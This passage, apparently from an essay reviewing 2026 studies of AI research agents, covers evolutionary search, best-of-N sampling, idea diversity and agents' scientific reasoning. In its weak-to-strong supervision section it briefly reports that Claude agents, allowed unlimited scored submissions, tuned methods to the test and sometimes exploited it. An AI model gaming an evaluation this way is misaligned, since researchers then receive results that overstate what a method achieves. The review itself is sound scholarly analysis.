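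Wan and colleagues also left out a comparison with independent draws from the same model, which had proved so damaging to Smith's scaffold. If a score of 1 stands for roughly the best packing known, as their figures suggest, the independent draws of Gideoni and colleagues reached about 0.999 on this problem for $20. This shows that a good score on circle packing doesn't require a planner, but it doesn't show that LoongFlow's planner is useless, because the draws came from a different model.

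Evolution has a clearer advantage in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, where Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used ShinkaEvolve to speed up programs for least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear relationship to data. They compared the two approaches on only one task, where evolution made the starting program 1.71 times as fast and best-of-N sampling made it 1.48 times as fast. Lange is one of ShinkaEvolve's developers.

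The kind of task may matter more here than who ran the test. Pirazzini and Lange took apart one of their evolved programs and found that its speed came from several separate changes. It stopped calculating sooner, compressed the data with less computation, kept a smaller compressed version, and had tidier code. A search that builds on earlier programs can collect such changes one by one, while a program generated independently has to contain all of them at once.

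Suppose four changes each speed up a program, and each appears in a given proposal with probability 0.2. Only one independent draw in 625 contains all four. A search that keeps every useful change it finds collects all four in about ten steps on average, provided the changes don't interfere with one another. The model doesn't need to know which changes will help, so evolution can beat independent draws by a wide margin even if its variations are completely undirected. Evolution's win on the least-squares problem therefore shows the value of accumulating improvements, but is little evidence of whether the model reasons from its results.

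### What "reasoning adds little" means

Smith concludes that agents do not "reason their way past what training placed in the weights", and describes automated research as "sampling, selection, and remixing". The results are a serious problem for anyone who sells an elaborate scaffold, but the conclusion goes too far in suggesting that agents search blindly.

The independent draws that Smith calls "blind sampling" were undirected with respect to feedback, because they did not use earlier results, but they were directed by the model's training. A typical draw from GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 because the model had learned how to write motif-finding programs. A program made by combining instructions at random would almost never run, let alone find motifs. The program that beat STREME used two techniques long familiar to specialists, counting short DNA sequences and refining patterns statistically, along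 with some newer combinations.

When training supplies good proposals, anything added to sampling can help only a little. In the ten-idea example, the best of five well-informed draws already succeeded 97 percent of the time, so feedback could add at most 3 percentage points. If only 2 percent of draws succeed, the best of five succeeds about 10 percent of the time, leaving 90 points to gain. A tie between a loop and best-of-N sampling can therefore mean either that the loop's reasoning is poor or that the model's training made further reasoning unnecessary. The second explanation is quite likely in nearly all of these studies, because they used problems with a large published literature.

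The draws also included reasoning. Gideoni and colleagues let the model think for up to 1,024 tokens before writing each program, and each of Smith's draws was a whole working session of about a million tokens. Neither study removed this reasoning. They tested whether carrying reasoning and records from one attempt to the next helps, and with these models it mostly didn't. A model that was better at working out why an attempt failed might gain more from this.

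It is also hard to define what it means for an agent to go beyond its training. A language model gives almost any program some tiny probability, so every discovery is "in the weights" in a sense. We can test whether an agent has gone beyond its training only if we limit the number of draws. If a program turns up once in a million draws and a loop reaches it in 15 attempts, the loop has done what sampling could not do in practice. Smith scored 197 independent draws on the held-out benchmark, and no type of loop reliably beat the best of them. This is good evidence that the loops were worth no more than about 200 draws on this task, but it doesn't show what they could do on a problem where 200 draws find nothing.

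None of these comparisons includes a proposer without the model's training. The closest is another test by Pirazzini and Lange, which compared language-model evolution with two methods that use no language model. One tried 200 random settings of the starting program, and the other used a statistical rule to choose which settings to try next. Evolution beat both, though its lead over the statistical method was modest. But the two methods chose from a set of settings that Pirazzini and Lange had put together with extensive expert knowledge. Without that help, they write, evolution would have won by a large margin.

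## Experiments that change what the proposer is told

A more direct test of whether knowledge guides a model's proposals is to change what the model knows when it makes them. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, argue that knowing less about a task does not make a model's best ideas worse. They think a detailed task description makes a model fall back on the usual methods, so an AI scientist should come up with ideas while knowing little about the problem and use its knowledge to decide which ones to test.

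### Withholding the task

Xu and colleagues split the work into two steps. First, a model reads an account of the task, searches for a paper in a field named in the prompt, and picks one mechanism from the paper to borrow. The second step uses the full task description to turn the mechanism into a program, which the task's evaluator scores. Xu and colleagues vary only the account that the model reads in the first step.

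One of their 12 tasks is to rank genes by how strongly their activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. A vague account of it mentions only samples on a two-dimensional lattice and features whose variation may be organized across it. A fuller account says that the problem is to find spatially variable genes. Xu and colleagues measure how much an account I gives away about the full description S in bits:

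inf(I) = log₂ P(S | I) − log₂ P(S)

P(S) is the probability a language model gives to the text of the description, and P(S | I) is the probability it gives after reading the account. Each bit doubles the probability. The lattice account scores 11.2 bits, so it makes the description about 2,400 times as probable, and the account that mentions genes scores 22.2 bits. The score measures how much more predictable the description becomes, not how much the account helps with the task, so a sentence about file formats could score higher than a good hint.

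Five models each made 112 proposals per task in every condition. The tasks came from cell biology, spacecraft trajectories, machine learning and the prediction of brain activity in zebrafish. For comparison, the models also received three prompts from earlier work, one to look for analogies, one to search across fields and one to search freely.

Xu and colleagues scored creativity with Simonton's formula, (1 − p) · u · (1 − v), which multiplies originality, utility and non-obviousness. To estimate originality, they had a language model group each batch of 112 proposals by idea. On their logarithmic scale, an idea that appears once scores 1, one that appears ten times scores 0.51, and one that fills the whole batch scores 0. Utility is a program's improvement over the baseline, divided by the largest improvement any proposal achieved on that task. To estimate non-obviousness, they had another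 model judge how strongly existing knowledge suggested that the idea would work.

| Condition | Top creativity | Top utility | Mean originality | Mean non-obviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information | 0.530 ± 0.043 | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 0.713 ± 0.012 |
| Same prompt, full information | 0.462 ± 0.045 | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.926 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.015 |
| Look for analogies | 0.429 ± 0.049 | 0.508 ± 0.050 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | 0.492 ± 0.037 |
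| Search across fields | 0.369 ± 0.052 | 0.531 ± 0.045 | 0.871 ± 0.012 | 0.263 ± 0.020 |
| Search freely | 0.117 ± 0.025 | 0.530 ± 0.050 | 0.598 ± 0.020 | 0.104 ± 0.015 |

Figures after ± are standard errors. "Top" means the average of the best 1 percent, which in a batch of 112 is about one proposal.

### Rarer ideas, but hardly better ones

Withholding the task clearly made the ideas rarer and less obvious, with both differences more than five times their standard errors. The evidence on usefulness is much weaker. The top utility scores differ by 0.047, and if the two conditions were independent, the standard error of that difference would be √(0.041² + 0.043²), or about 0.059, so the gap could easily be chance. Both conditions used the same models and tasks, so a paired comparison might detect a smaller effect, but it can't be done from these figures.

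The lead in creativity, 0.068, is barely larger than its standard error of 0.062, and it could arise without better ideas. Two of the three factors in the score are originality, meaning rarity, and non-obviousness, so the stranger of two equally useful ideas counts as more creative. The product of mean originality and mean non-obviousness was 21 percent higher with limited information than with full information (0.68 versus 0.56), while creativity was 15 percent higher. The free search also shows that ideas can score low on these two factors and still be useful, since its ideas were by far the most common and obvious, but its best ones were about as useful as those of every other condition.

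Xu and colleagues also report that batches made with less information contained a larger share of the most useful 1 percent of proposals. But their trend line follows the 95th percentile of the batches, so it describes unusually successful batches and gives little information about typical ones.

Top scores can't show whether knowledge makes the average proposal better, either. Suppose full information gives proposals an average utility of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while limited information gives an average of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 112 proposals will score about 0.53 with full information and 0.61 with limited information. The better-informed model makes better proposals on average but loses because only the best one counts. This is an argument for withholding information when many proposals can be tested, but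 doing so would be a poor policy when only three can be.

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect information to hurt. In their model, each idea i has a score aᵢ for how strongly the task brings it to mind, and the chance of proposing it is proportional to exp(λaᵢ), where λ grows with the amount of information. A larger λ concentrates the proposals on a few ideas and so makes them less original. Its effect on usefulness depends on which ideas the task brings to mind. In the earlier ten-idea example, information that makes each good idea four times as likely as each bad one raises a draw's chance of success from 20 to 50 percent, while information that makes each bad idea four times as likely as each good one lowers it to 6 percent. Xu and colleagues prove that information makes the best proposal worse, but their proof assumes that the task brings more useful ideas to mind less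 readily. That assumption is the point in dispute, though it may hold for well-studied problems where everyone has already tried the obvious methods.

The word "blind" is also too strong, because the step that writes the code has the whole task description, including the existing baselines, and can fit the borrowed mechanism to the problem. The prompt also names the field to search, with or without the task description. With full information and a named field, originality was already 0.926, compared with 0.598 for the free search, and withholding the task added only 0.029. The prompts differ in other ways too, but naming a field probably did more to spread the ideas out than withholding the task did.

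Five PhD-level researchers checked the automatic judgments. They agreed with 84 percent of the pairs that the model had grouped as the same idea, but with only 73 percent of the pairs it had separated, so the originality scores are probably somewhat too high. They also rated the non-obviousness of 150 successful proposals from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated with the automatic score at 0.56, and proposals made with limited information averaged 3.64, compared with 2.97 for the analogy prompt. These ratings confirm that experts find the ideas surprising, but they don't isolate the effect of withholding the task, because the researchers didn't rate proposals made with the same prompt and full information.

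### Strange ideas in a complete search

The results are more encouraging when the method is part of a longer search. Xu and colleagues added it to SimpleTES, an existing AI-scientist workflow, and ran both versions with the model Kimi-K3 on five of the tasks. Each version ran four parallel searches for ten rounds. The version with the method reached a higher final score on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if the two were equally good. Adding the method raised the score for detecting anomalies in data from 0.629 to 0.679 and the score for ranking genes from 0.906 to 0.918.

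The winning program for genes borrowed a technique that chemists use to find the easiest path of a reaction. It lets each gene's activity even out across the tissue like heat, and calculates a force that is zero for pure noise and grows with the strength of the pattern. A model that started from the usual methods for this task would be unlikely to think of this approach. But working out that the force should be zero for pure noise took a good understanding of the problem, which came in while the program was already being built.

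Unlike plain SimpleTES, the improved workflow also had a learned screener, trained on the results of about 40,000 earlier proposals for the same set of tasks. Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately on two of the tasks, and limiting the information without using the screener still beat plain SimpleTES. This is the study's best evidence that the approach finds better programs and not just odder ones. However, no version used the same prompt with the full task, so the named field could again explain some of the gain.

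Giving a proposer more information can also make it more original. The system in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) forms proposals by transforming concepts and relations that it finds in earlier research. Its methods were more novel than those from a single prompt or from The AI Scientist, and when the same agent carried out each system's ideas, its ideas won more comparisons than those of any other AI method. This result is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, who removed knowledge of the task, because the information added here came from the literature. Both results suggest that a model's first proposals for a familiar task poorly represent what it could propose.

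### Nine agents on one problem

This weakness matters more when several agents run in parallel, because they may all start with the same ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues encountered the problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, when they gave a team of agents the open AI safety question of how to train a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are.

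In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. It could learn only from the weak model's guesses, many of them wrong. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

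The team consisted of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Each had its own workspace, and all shared a forum for findings and a store of code. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each set of predictions. Wen and colleagues did not prescribe a workflow.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. This is a striking result, but it doesn't measure how well the agents chose their ideas. They had far more working hours than the two people, who weren't inventing new methods. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test and sometimes exploit it. The one method that the researchers tried on a production model brought no significant gain.

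Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, suggests that the volume of experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work. That would be a success for undirected search. But the agents' behavior doesn't quite fit this description. When they weren't given a workflow, they designed quick experiments that used little compute to check the assumption behind an idea before starting a full training run. They were therefore using what they learned about the problem to decide what to try.

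### Assigned directions

To keep the agents from all doing the same thing, Wen and colleagues gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools to examine a model's internals. They also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions, which improved more slowly and ended lower. Anthropic reports that this team still reached almost three times the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.69.

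The team without assignments soon lost its variety. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues then computed the entropy of the families in use at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Nine agents in nine different families give an entropy of 3.17 bits. If five move to self-training and the other four each stay in a different family, the entropy falls to 1.88 bits, and it reaches 0 when all nine work in the same family. Agents without assigned directions quickly crowded into a few families, especially self-training, while agents with assigned directions largely stayed varied.

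Agents are less likely to find a very good method if they all search in the same direction. Suppose each direction has a 20 percent chance of containing such a method, and an agent that works on a good direction will find it. Nine agents in one direction then have a 20 percent chance of success, while nine agents in nine independent directions have a 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 percent, chance that at least one succeeds. Spreading out would gain little if the agents already knew of a direction with a 90 percent chance. Assigning topics, the condition that the study calls "directed", therefore helps because the best topic isn't known in advance. Wen and colleagues evidently didn't know which topics would work, since they write that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. In one such method, which they describe as "alien", the strong model trains only on the half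 of the examples whose labels best fit its own internal grouping of the data.

The comparison rests on one team per condition, so a second pair of teams might show a larger or smaller difference. Wen and colleagues calculated uncertainty in the entropy by resampling individual agents, but agents that read the same forum influence one another, so nine of them are not nine independent trials. The loss of variety itself is more credible because others have found it too. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 study of agents that develop research proposals together, reports that deference to authority suppresses variety and that stronger models add less and less variety even though each of their proposals is better.

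### Ideas listed in advance

Wen and colleagues also tried giving the agents much more specific directions. Before the search began, Claude wrote a large pool of concrete research ideas for the agents to work on, and progress was far worse. The pool was heavily skewed toward a few approaches, again including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents committed to these ideas kept using computing time on them after the first bad signs, when they would otherwise have moved it elsewhere.

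These results come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale. They also mix two causes, because the pool both narrowed the ideas and stopped the agents from changing course. Still, the first ideas in these runs were poor, and the agents did better when they could form new ones in response to results. This complements the finding that independent draws often match elaborate loops, which alone might suggest that a model's first ideas are as good as any it will have later. The difference may lie in the problem. A model has seen thousands of solutions to packing problems and motif finding, but few good methods existed for weak-to-strong supervision, so training could supply less of the answer.

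A fixed workflow also hurt performance. When the agents had to propose, plan, write code, test and analyze in a set order, they rushed from an untested assumption to a full experiment. Smith's full scaffold failed because its files grew too long, but in both cases structure meant to make an agent more scientific made it worse.

Wen and colleagues argue that agents should guide their own search instead of leaving it to an evolutionary algorithm. Their example is a run that fails because the gradients, which set the size of each training step, explode. An evolutionary search receives only the bad score and may drop the approach. An agent that reads the training log can see what went wrong, lower the learning rate and rerun the experiment. If 70 percent of first attempts at a sound idea fail for trivial reasons, a search that drops an idea after one bad score keeps 30 percent of its sound ideas,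 while an agent that can repair half of those failures keeps 65 percent.

Wen and colleagues argue convincingly about a search that receives only scores, and they identify a kind of direction that a count of successes would miss. But they offer no measured comparison with an evolutionary system, and some evolutionary systems now read logs too. They concede that evolutionary search is good at maintaining variety, because it can give extra weight to neglected directions. Their own agents couldn't maintain variety without assigned topics.

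### Asking for similar ideas

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest experimental case for variety. The study used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. Across 11,000 runs with six models, the researchers measured the variety of machine-learning model types in an agent's first five ideas. Agents with more variety won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the runs fell into two clusters, stronger models with varied ideas and weaker models with less varied ones, so the stronger models may have won more medals because they wrote better code.

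Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore changed the variety of ideas directly. Their normal agents, which used DeepSeek R1, saw descriptions of their earlier drafts and were told to vary their approach and to move from simple to complex ideas. The altered agents' prompt omitted both instructions and asked for ideas *similar* to the earlier drafts. On 22 competitions, the share of runs that won a medal fell from 45.5 to 38.6 percent with one search method and from 47.0 to 38.6 percent with another.

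About half of this drop came from two of the 22 competitions, both on converting written text into the words a speaker would say. The medal rate must therefore have fallen by roughly 40 percentage points in those two and by only about 4 points on average in the other 20. In the two competitions, the altered agents kept trying to use one large language model, T5, and kept running out of time. The normal agents sometimes made the same mistake but also tried other approaches that worked. Variety helped mainly by giving the agent alternatives when it couldn't carry out an idea.

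In a test reported in the appendix, the agents lost all three aids to variety, including the descriptions of earlier drafts, but were not asked for similar ideas. They won medals in 44 to 46 percent of runs, about as often as the normal agents that used the same search method. This held at sampling temperatures from 0.05 to 2, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. So the aids had no visible benefit, and the damage came from asking for similar ideas. Besides reducing variety, that request may have kept agents from abandoning a first idea they judged to be bad.

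### Why variety helped on one benchmark and not the other

Zou and colleagues found no such benefit in FML-bench. Over 324 runs, the number of distinct code clusters an agent visited per working step had a correlation of 0.012 with its final improvement, indistinguishable from zero. How far the agent got from the original code had a slightly higher correlation with improvement, 0.115. OpenEvolve visited the most clusters per working step but stayed closest to the original code, which suggests that an agent can visit many clusters by making only small variations.

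An earlier, eight-task version of the benchmark by Zou and colleagues had instead reported that broader exploration went with better results on several tasks. It measured breadth by the average distance of an agent's programs from their midpoint. In the later paper, which covers 18 tasks, the same measure has a correlation with success of 0.094 and is no longer statistically significant. The earlier finding now looks fragile, although the comparison isn't exact because the new version also changed the agents' code editor and other parts of the setup.

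Part of the conflict with MLE-bench comes from the starting point. MLE-bench agents must build a working program from data and a description, so an agent that tries only one approach has nothing to submit if it fails. FML-bench agents start from working code, and between 73 and 89 percent of their steps produced a valid result, so they have less need for other approaches to fall back on. The model matters for the same reason. FML-bench used the newer GPT-5.4, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues themselves expect this benefit of variety to shrink as models get better at writing code.

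The two studies also address different questions. Zou and colleagues compared agents that naturally differed in how much they varied their ideas. They did not force any agent to repeat itself, so their comparison can miss the harm of extreme sameness. The appendix result on MLE-bench agrees with theirs, since removing the aids did no harm there either.

Pooling all the runs into one correlation can also hide effects within tasks. Every agent in FML-bench averaged at least 0.79 on the task of making a model forget facts, and none averaged more than 0.014 on one of the image-recognition tasks, so most of the variation in scores is between tasks. If the tasks that call for more varied code also happen to be harder, the pooled correlation could miss a benefit of variety within each task. The near-zero correlation is good evidence that the number of distinct programs doesn't predict success across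 tasks, but weak evidence that variety never causes it.

Together, the experiments support variety as a hedge when an agent may be unable to carry out its first idea or when parallel agents would otherwise duplicate each other's work. They don't support continually increasing variety for a single agent that already has a working program.

### Directions researchers would be unlikely to think of

A language model asked for varied ideas still generates them from its own tendencies. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) took the choice of direction away from the language model in *The Alien Space of Science*. They looked for combinations of concepts that make sense together but that few existing researchers are in a position to think of.

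Their method begins with 16,068 papers about language models. A language model breaks each paper's methods into short statements, and a clustering algorithm merges similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". A typical paper combines about three. Two small models then learn from these combinations. One estimates coherence, meaning how plausibly a set of atoms could occur in the same paper. The other compares a set with the past work of 39,791 authors and counts it as available if several of them, not just one unusually broad author, have done work close to it.

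The sampler ranks all 3.35 million possible sets of three atoms by

F = 0.3 · z_C + 0.7 · z_U

where z_C is a set's coherence and z_U its unavailability, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A set that is 1 standard deviation above average in coherence and 2 in unavailability scores 1.7. One that is 2.5 above average in coherence but only average in unavailability scores 0.75. A language model then writes up the top 300 sets as research ideas.

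When Claude Opus 4.7 chose its own combinations in 300 separate calls, its ideas were only as varied as about 57 completely different ones. The sampler's 300 were as varied as about 225. When Claude wrote all 300 in a single session and could see what it had already proposed, the figure was about 198. Much of the apparent lack of variety in a model's ideas therefore comes from asking it the same question repeatedly without showing it its earlier answers.

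Ten raters with postgraduate degrees scored the quality of the ideas, giving both the sampler's and Claude's an average of 4.03 and random combinations 3.75. With only ten ideas per method, this shows little more than that the unusual ideas weren't obviously worse. Artiles and colleagues then had an automated research pipeline develop the same ideas and write reports on them. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpreting the inner workings of models at the start, and eight were by the end. None of the sampler's ideas drifted this way. The loss of variety that Wen and colleagues saw across a team can apparently also happen within a single line of research, as an agent refines an unusual idea into a familiar one.

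Artiles and colleagues also trained the two small models on papers from before 2025 and tested whether they could predict combinations that appeared in 2025. When the 1.14 million candidates were ranked by coherence alone, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations published that year, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Most of those 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 published combinations that hadn't, the top 10,000 included 29 when ranked by coherence alone and 40 when unavailability was given a weight of 0.4, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

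The additional eleven are weak evidence for the unavailability score, and the test is poorly suited to it. A combination that researchers published within a year was evidently available to someone. If the score works perfectly, its best suggestions should be missing from the next year's papers, but so should bad suggestions. To tell the two apart, people would have to pursue the ideas and record how they turn out. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that this would take years. Two of them also founded the company that funded the work and sells tools for finding research directions.

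The sampler is directed toward ideas that resemble a paper and away from ideas researchers would think of anyway. Neither of its models learned from experimental results, so it cannot select ideas for whether they will work. In that respect it is closer to Campbell's blind variation than the method named after it, in which the model still picks the mechanism it rates most promising.

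## Observations of agents at work

Most of the experiments described so far gave an agent a task with a score to raise. Other researchers have watched agents work on problems closer to ordinary research. They have classified what the agents wrote, compared the agents' ideas with published work, or asked experts to grade the results. These studies seldom change what an agent knows, so they show which ideas agents have and how agents use them, but give only indirect evidence of where the ideas came from.

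### Labeling every step

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to form hypotheses and choose tests, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The agents used GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) or the open model GPT-OSS-120B (2025).

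The researchers studied the reasoning in a sample of traces (full records of a run) from agents that wrote out their thoughts between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps in each trace as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and backed each label with a quotation. In a second pass, it linked related steps, such as a test and the hypothesis it addressed. This turned each trace into a graph, which the researchers searched for patterns such as a hypothesis with no test. On 25 traces, human experts agreed with the model's labels 95.7 percent of the time and with each other 92.6 percent of the time.

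| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Evidence leads to a hypothesis | 65% |
| The agent leaves a hypothesis untested | 53% |
| The agent ignores evidence it has gathered | 68% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one trace, an agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway.

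Ríos-García and colleagues stress the figures of 68 and 26 percent, which describe what agents do with results and existing ideas. The first row is more relevant to how ideas arise. In about two-thirds of traces, a hypothesis grew out of evidence the agent had collected, which is a sign of directed search. The agents were much worse at testing hypotheses and dropping the bad ones. This is closer to the reverse of Campbell's theory, in which people generate ideas blindly and select among them carefully.

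The percentages count traces, not individual results, so an agent that used 90 percent of its results would still ignore at least one result in 65 percent of traces with ten results. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82 percent of traces, on tasks with a known procedure, where the best agents had nearly perfect scores. They ignored it in 60 percent of traces on tasks that called for hypotheses, where scores were much lower. The main results include no human traces, so they can't show whether a chemistry student would ignore evidence less often.

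In one experiment on what agents know, the researchers inserted part of an earlier run into the agent's history before a new attempt, as if the agent had already taken those steps. On most of the tasks with a known procedure, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise performance. On the ion and molecule tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. A person who understood why the first few steps were good could probably have continued from there, but these agents apparently couldn't, even though the inserted steps included the earlier run's reasoning.

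Ríos-García and colleagues estimate that the model's reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounts for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for only 1.5 percent. They conclude that better scaffolds can't repair the agents' reasoning. However, they compared only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the agent formats its actions. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence about scaffolds that change the search itself, for example by adding an evolutionary database or a planner.

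All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from studies that used other methods, and it suggests a somewhat different weakness.

### Ideas next to the literature

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied the ideas that agents propose. They gave agents sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 and asked for new research ideas, which produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They used four agent frameworks, including The AI Scientist, and a baseline in which the model answered a single prompt. Each ran on four small open models and GPT-5.4. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one demanded ideas "unlike anything seen before".

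To compare ideas, Tang and Yang converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two texts with vectors a and b is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as the texts differ more in meaning.

| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between items in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
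| Average distance from the center of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers themselves, and those in the other rows are later papers that cite at least one of them. By all four measures, the agents explored less than people did. Searching the literature helped agents get further from the starting papers, since the baseline that couldn't search had the lowest average distance, 0.265. GPT-5.4's ideas were closer together than those of any small model, so using a stronger model did not make the ideas more varied.

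The comparisons favor the human papers, however. When an agent combines five papers, its idea will tend to fall between them, and the midpoints of many such sets are less spread out than the papers themselves. A human paper counts as a follow-up if it cites even one of the five, perhaps only in passing, so it will naturally lie further from their center. The citation score is even weaker evidence. Nobody has cited the agents' ideas, so Tang and Yang averaged the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on real papers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual citations was only 0.155.

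Only 10.5 percent of the agents' ideas posed a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 percent included a new method. The agents mostly kept an existing question and looked for another way to answer it. Tang and Yang report no such figures for human follow-up papers, many of which surely do the same.

Agents that have to choose their own research questions may pick safe ones that give reliable results but teach them little. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two other AI models reviewed five papers by such agents. They rated the papers high on correctness and low on novelty and generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the paper's main answer to be partly predictable from how the agent had designed the study.

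Using several models instead of one adds only a little variety to the hypotheses they generate. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models from four companies the full text of about a hundred papers and asked for hypotheses that would extend the work. For the papers on materials science, two hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for two from the same model. Ten hypotheses from one model were as varied as 2.9 completely different ones, and ten from ten models were as varied as 3.6.

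Bisht and colleagues suspect that this sameness comes from training models to give answers people prefer, which tends to favor consensus. Their experiment can't confirm this because they did not test the same models without that training. The models also share much of their training text and had all just read the same paper, which could contribute to the sameness.

An agent's ideas can be narrow because of knowledge or habit, so narrowness is compatible with both directed and undirected search. Neither Tang and Yang nor Bisht and colleagues tested whether the ideas worked, so their measures can't distinguish knowledge from habit.

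### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, followed agents through whole projects. They used the main research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

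Experts who had spent months on the same questions rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But they thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, interesting and much like their own early approaches. The experts' work was unpublished, so the agents could not have copied the hypotheses from it. This is fairly good evidence of directed search at the start of a project.

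Once the first results came in, both agents cut their exploration short. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying another approach it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

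Dropping an idea after a small test is risky. Suppose two of the six approaches were sound and a quick test recognized a sound approach only 40 percent of the time. The agent would reject both 36 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if the test recognized sound approaches 90 percent of the time. The agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision also began with quick, small experiments, but for them this seemed to be a strength. They could score any method whenever they wanted, so a mistaken rejection was easier to discover.

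The agents sent drafts to a copy of the model that acted as a reviewer and to outside AI reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not prove that nothing would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They rarely started over with a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed approaches, though they often used such copies for other work.

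In Toulmin's terms, variation and selection were coupled in these projects, because negative results changed what the agents proposed next. However, the new proposals were mostly weaker versions of what the agents already had. Older models often kept beliefs that the evidence contradicted, whereas Opus 4.8 gave up its beliefs quickly, often on evidence too weak to justify doing so, and had trouble finding good replacements.

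Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent tried one hypothesis after another and used most of its budget before testing any at scale. It found more realistic data than the first agent, but it also produced a negative result and nothing new.

The study covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions to compare them with. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, others an inability to let go of an initial view of the problem. The logs fit both explanations. An experimenter could test this by giving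 a new agent the failed results without the old agent's notes. If the new agent found better approaches, the old agent's attachment to its initial view would be the more likely cause.

The research group Epoch AI found similar habits in newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that models given research tasks from its own work reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Kirgis and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch AI test in which three leading models played a complicated board game and could keep notes on it. After 30 games, they played no better than at the start.

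### The proofs of autumn 2026

These findings are hard to reconcile with AI systems' results in mathematics the same year. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In early December, Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. People had worked on these problems for decades, so the systems can't have been just repeating published solutions.

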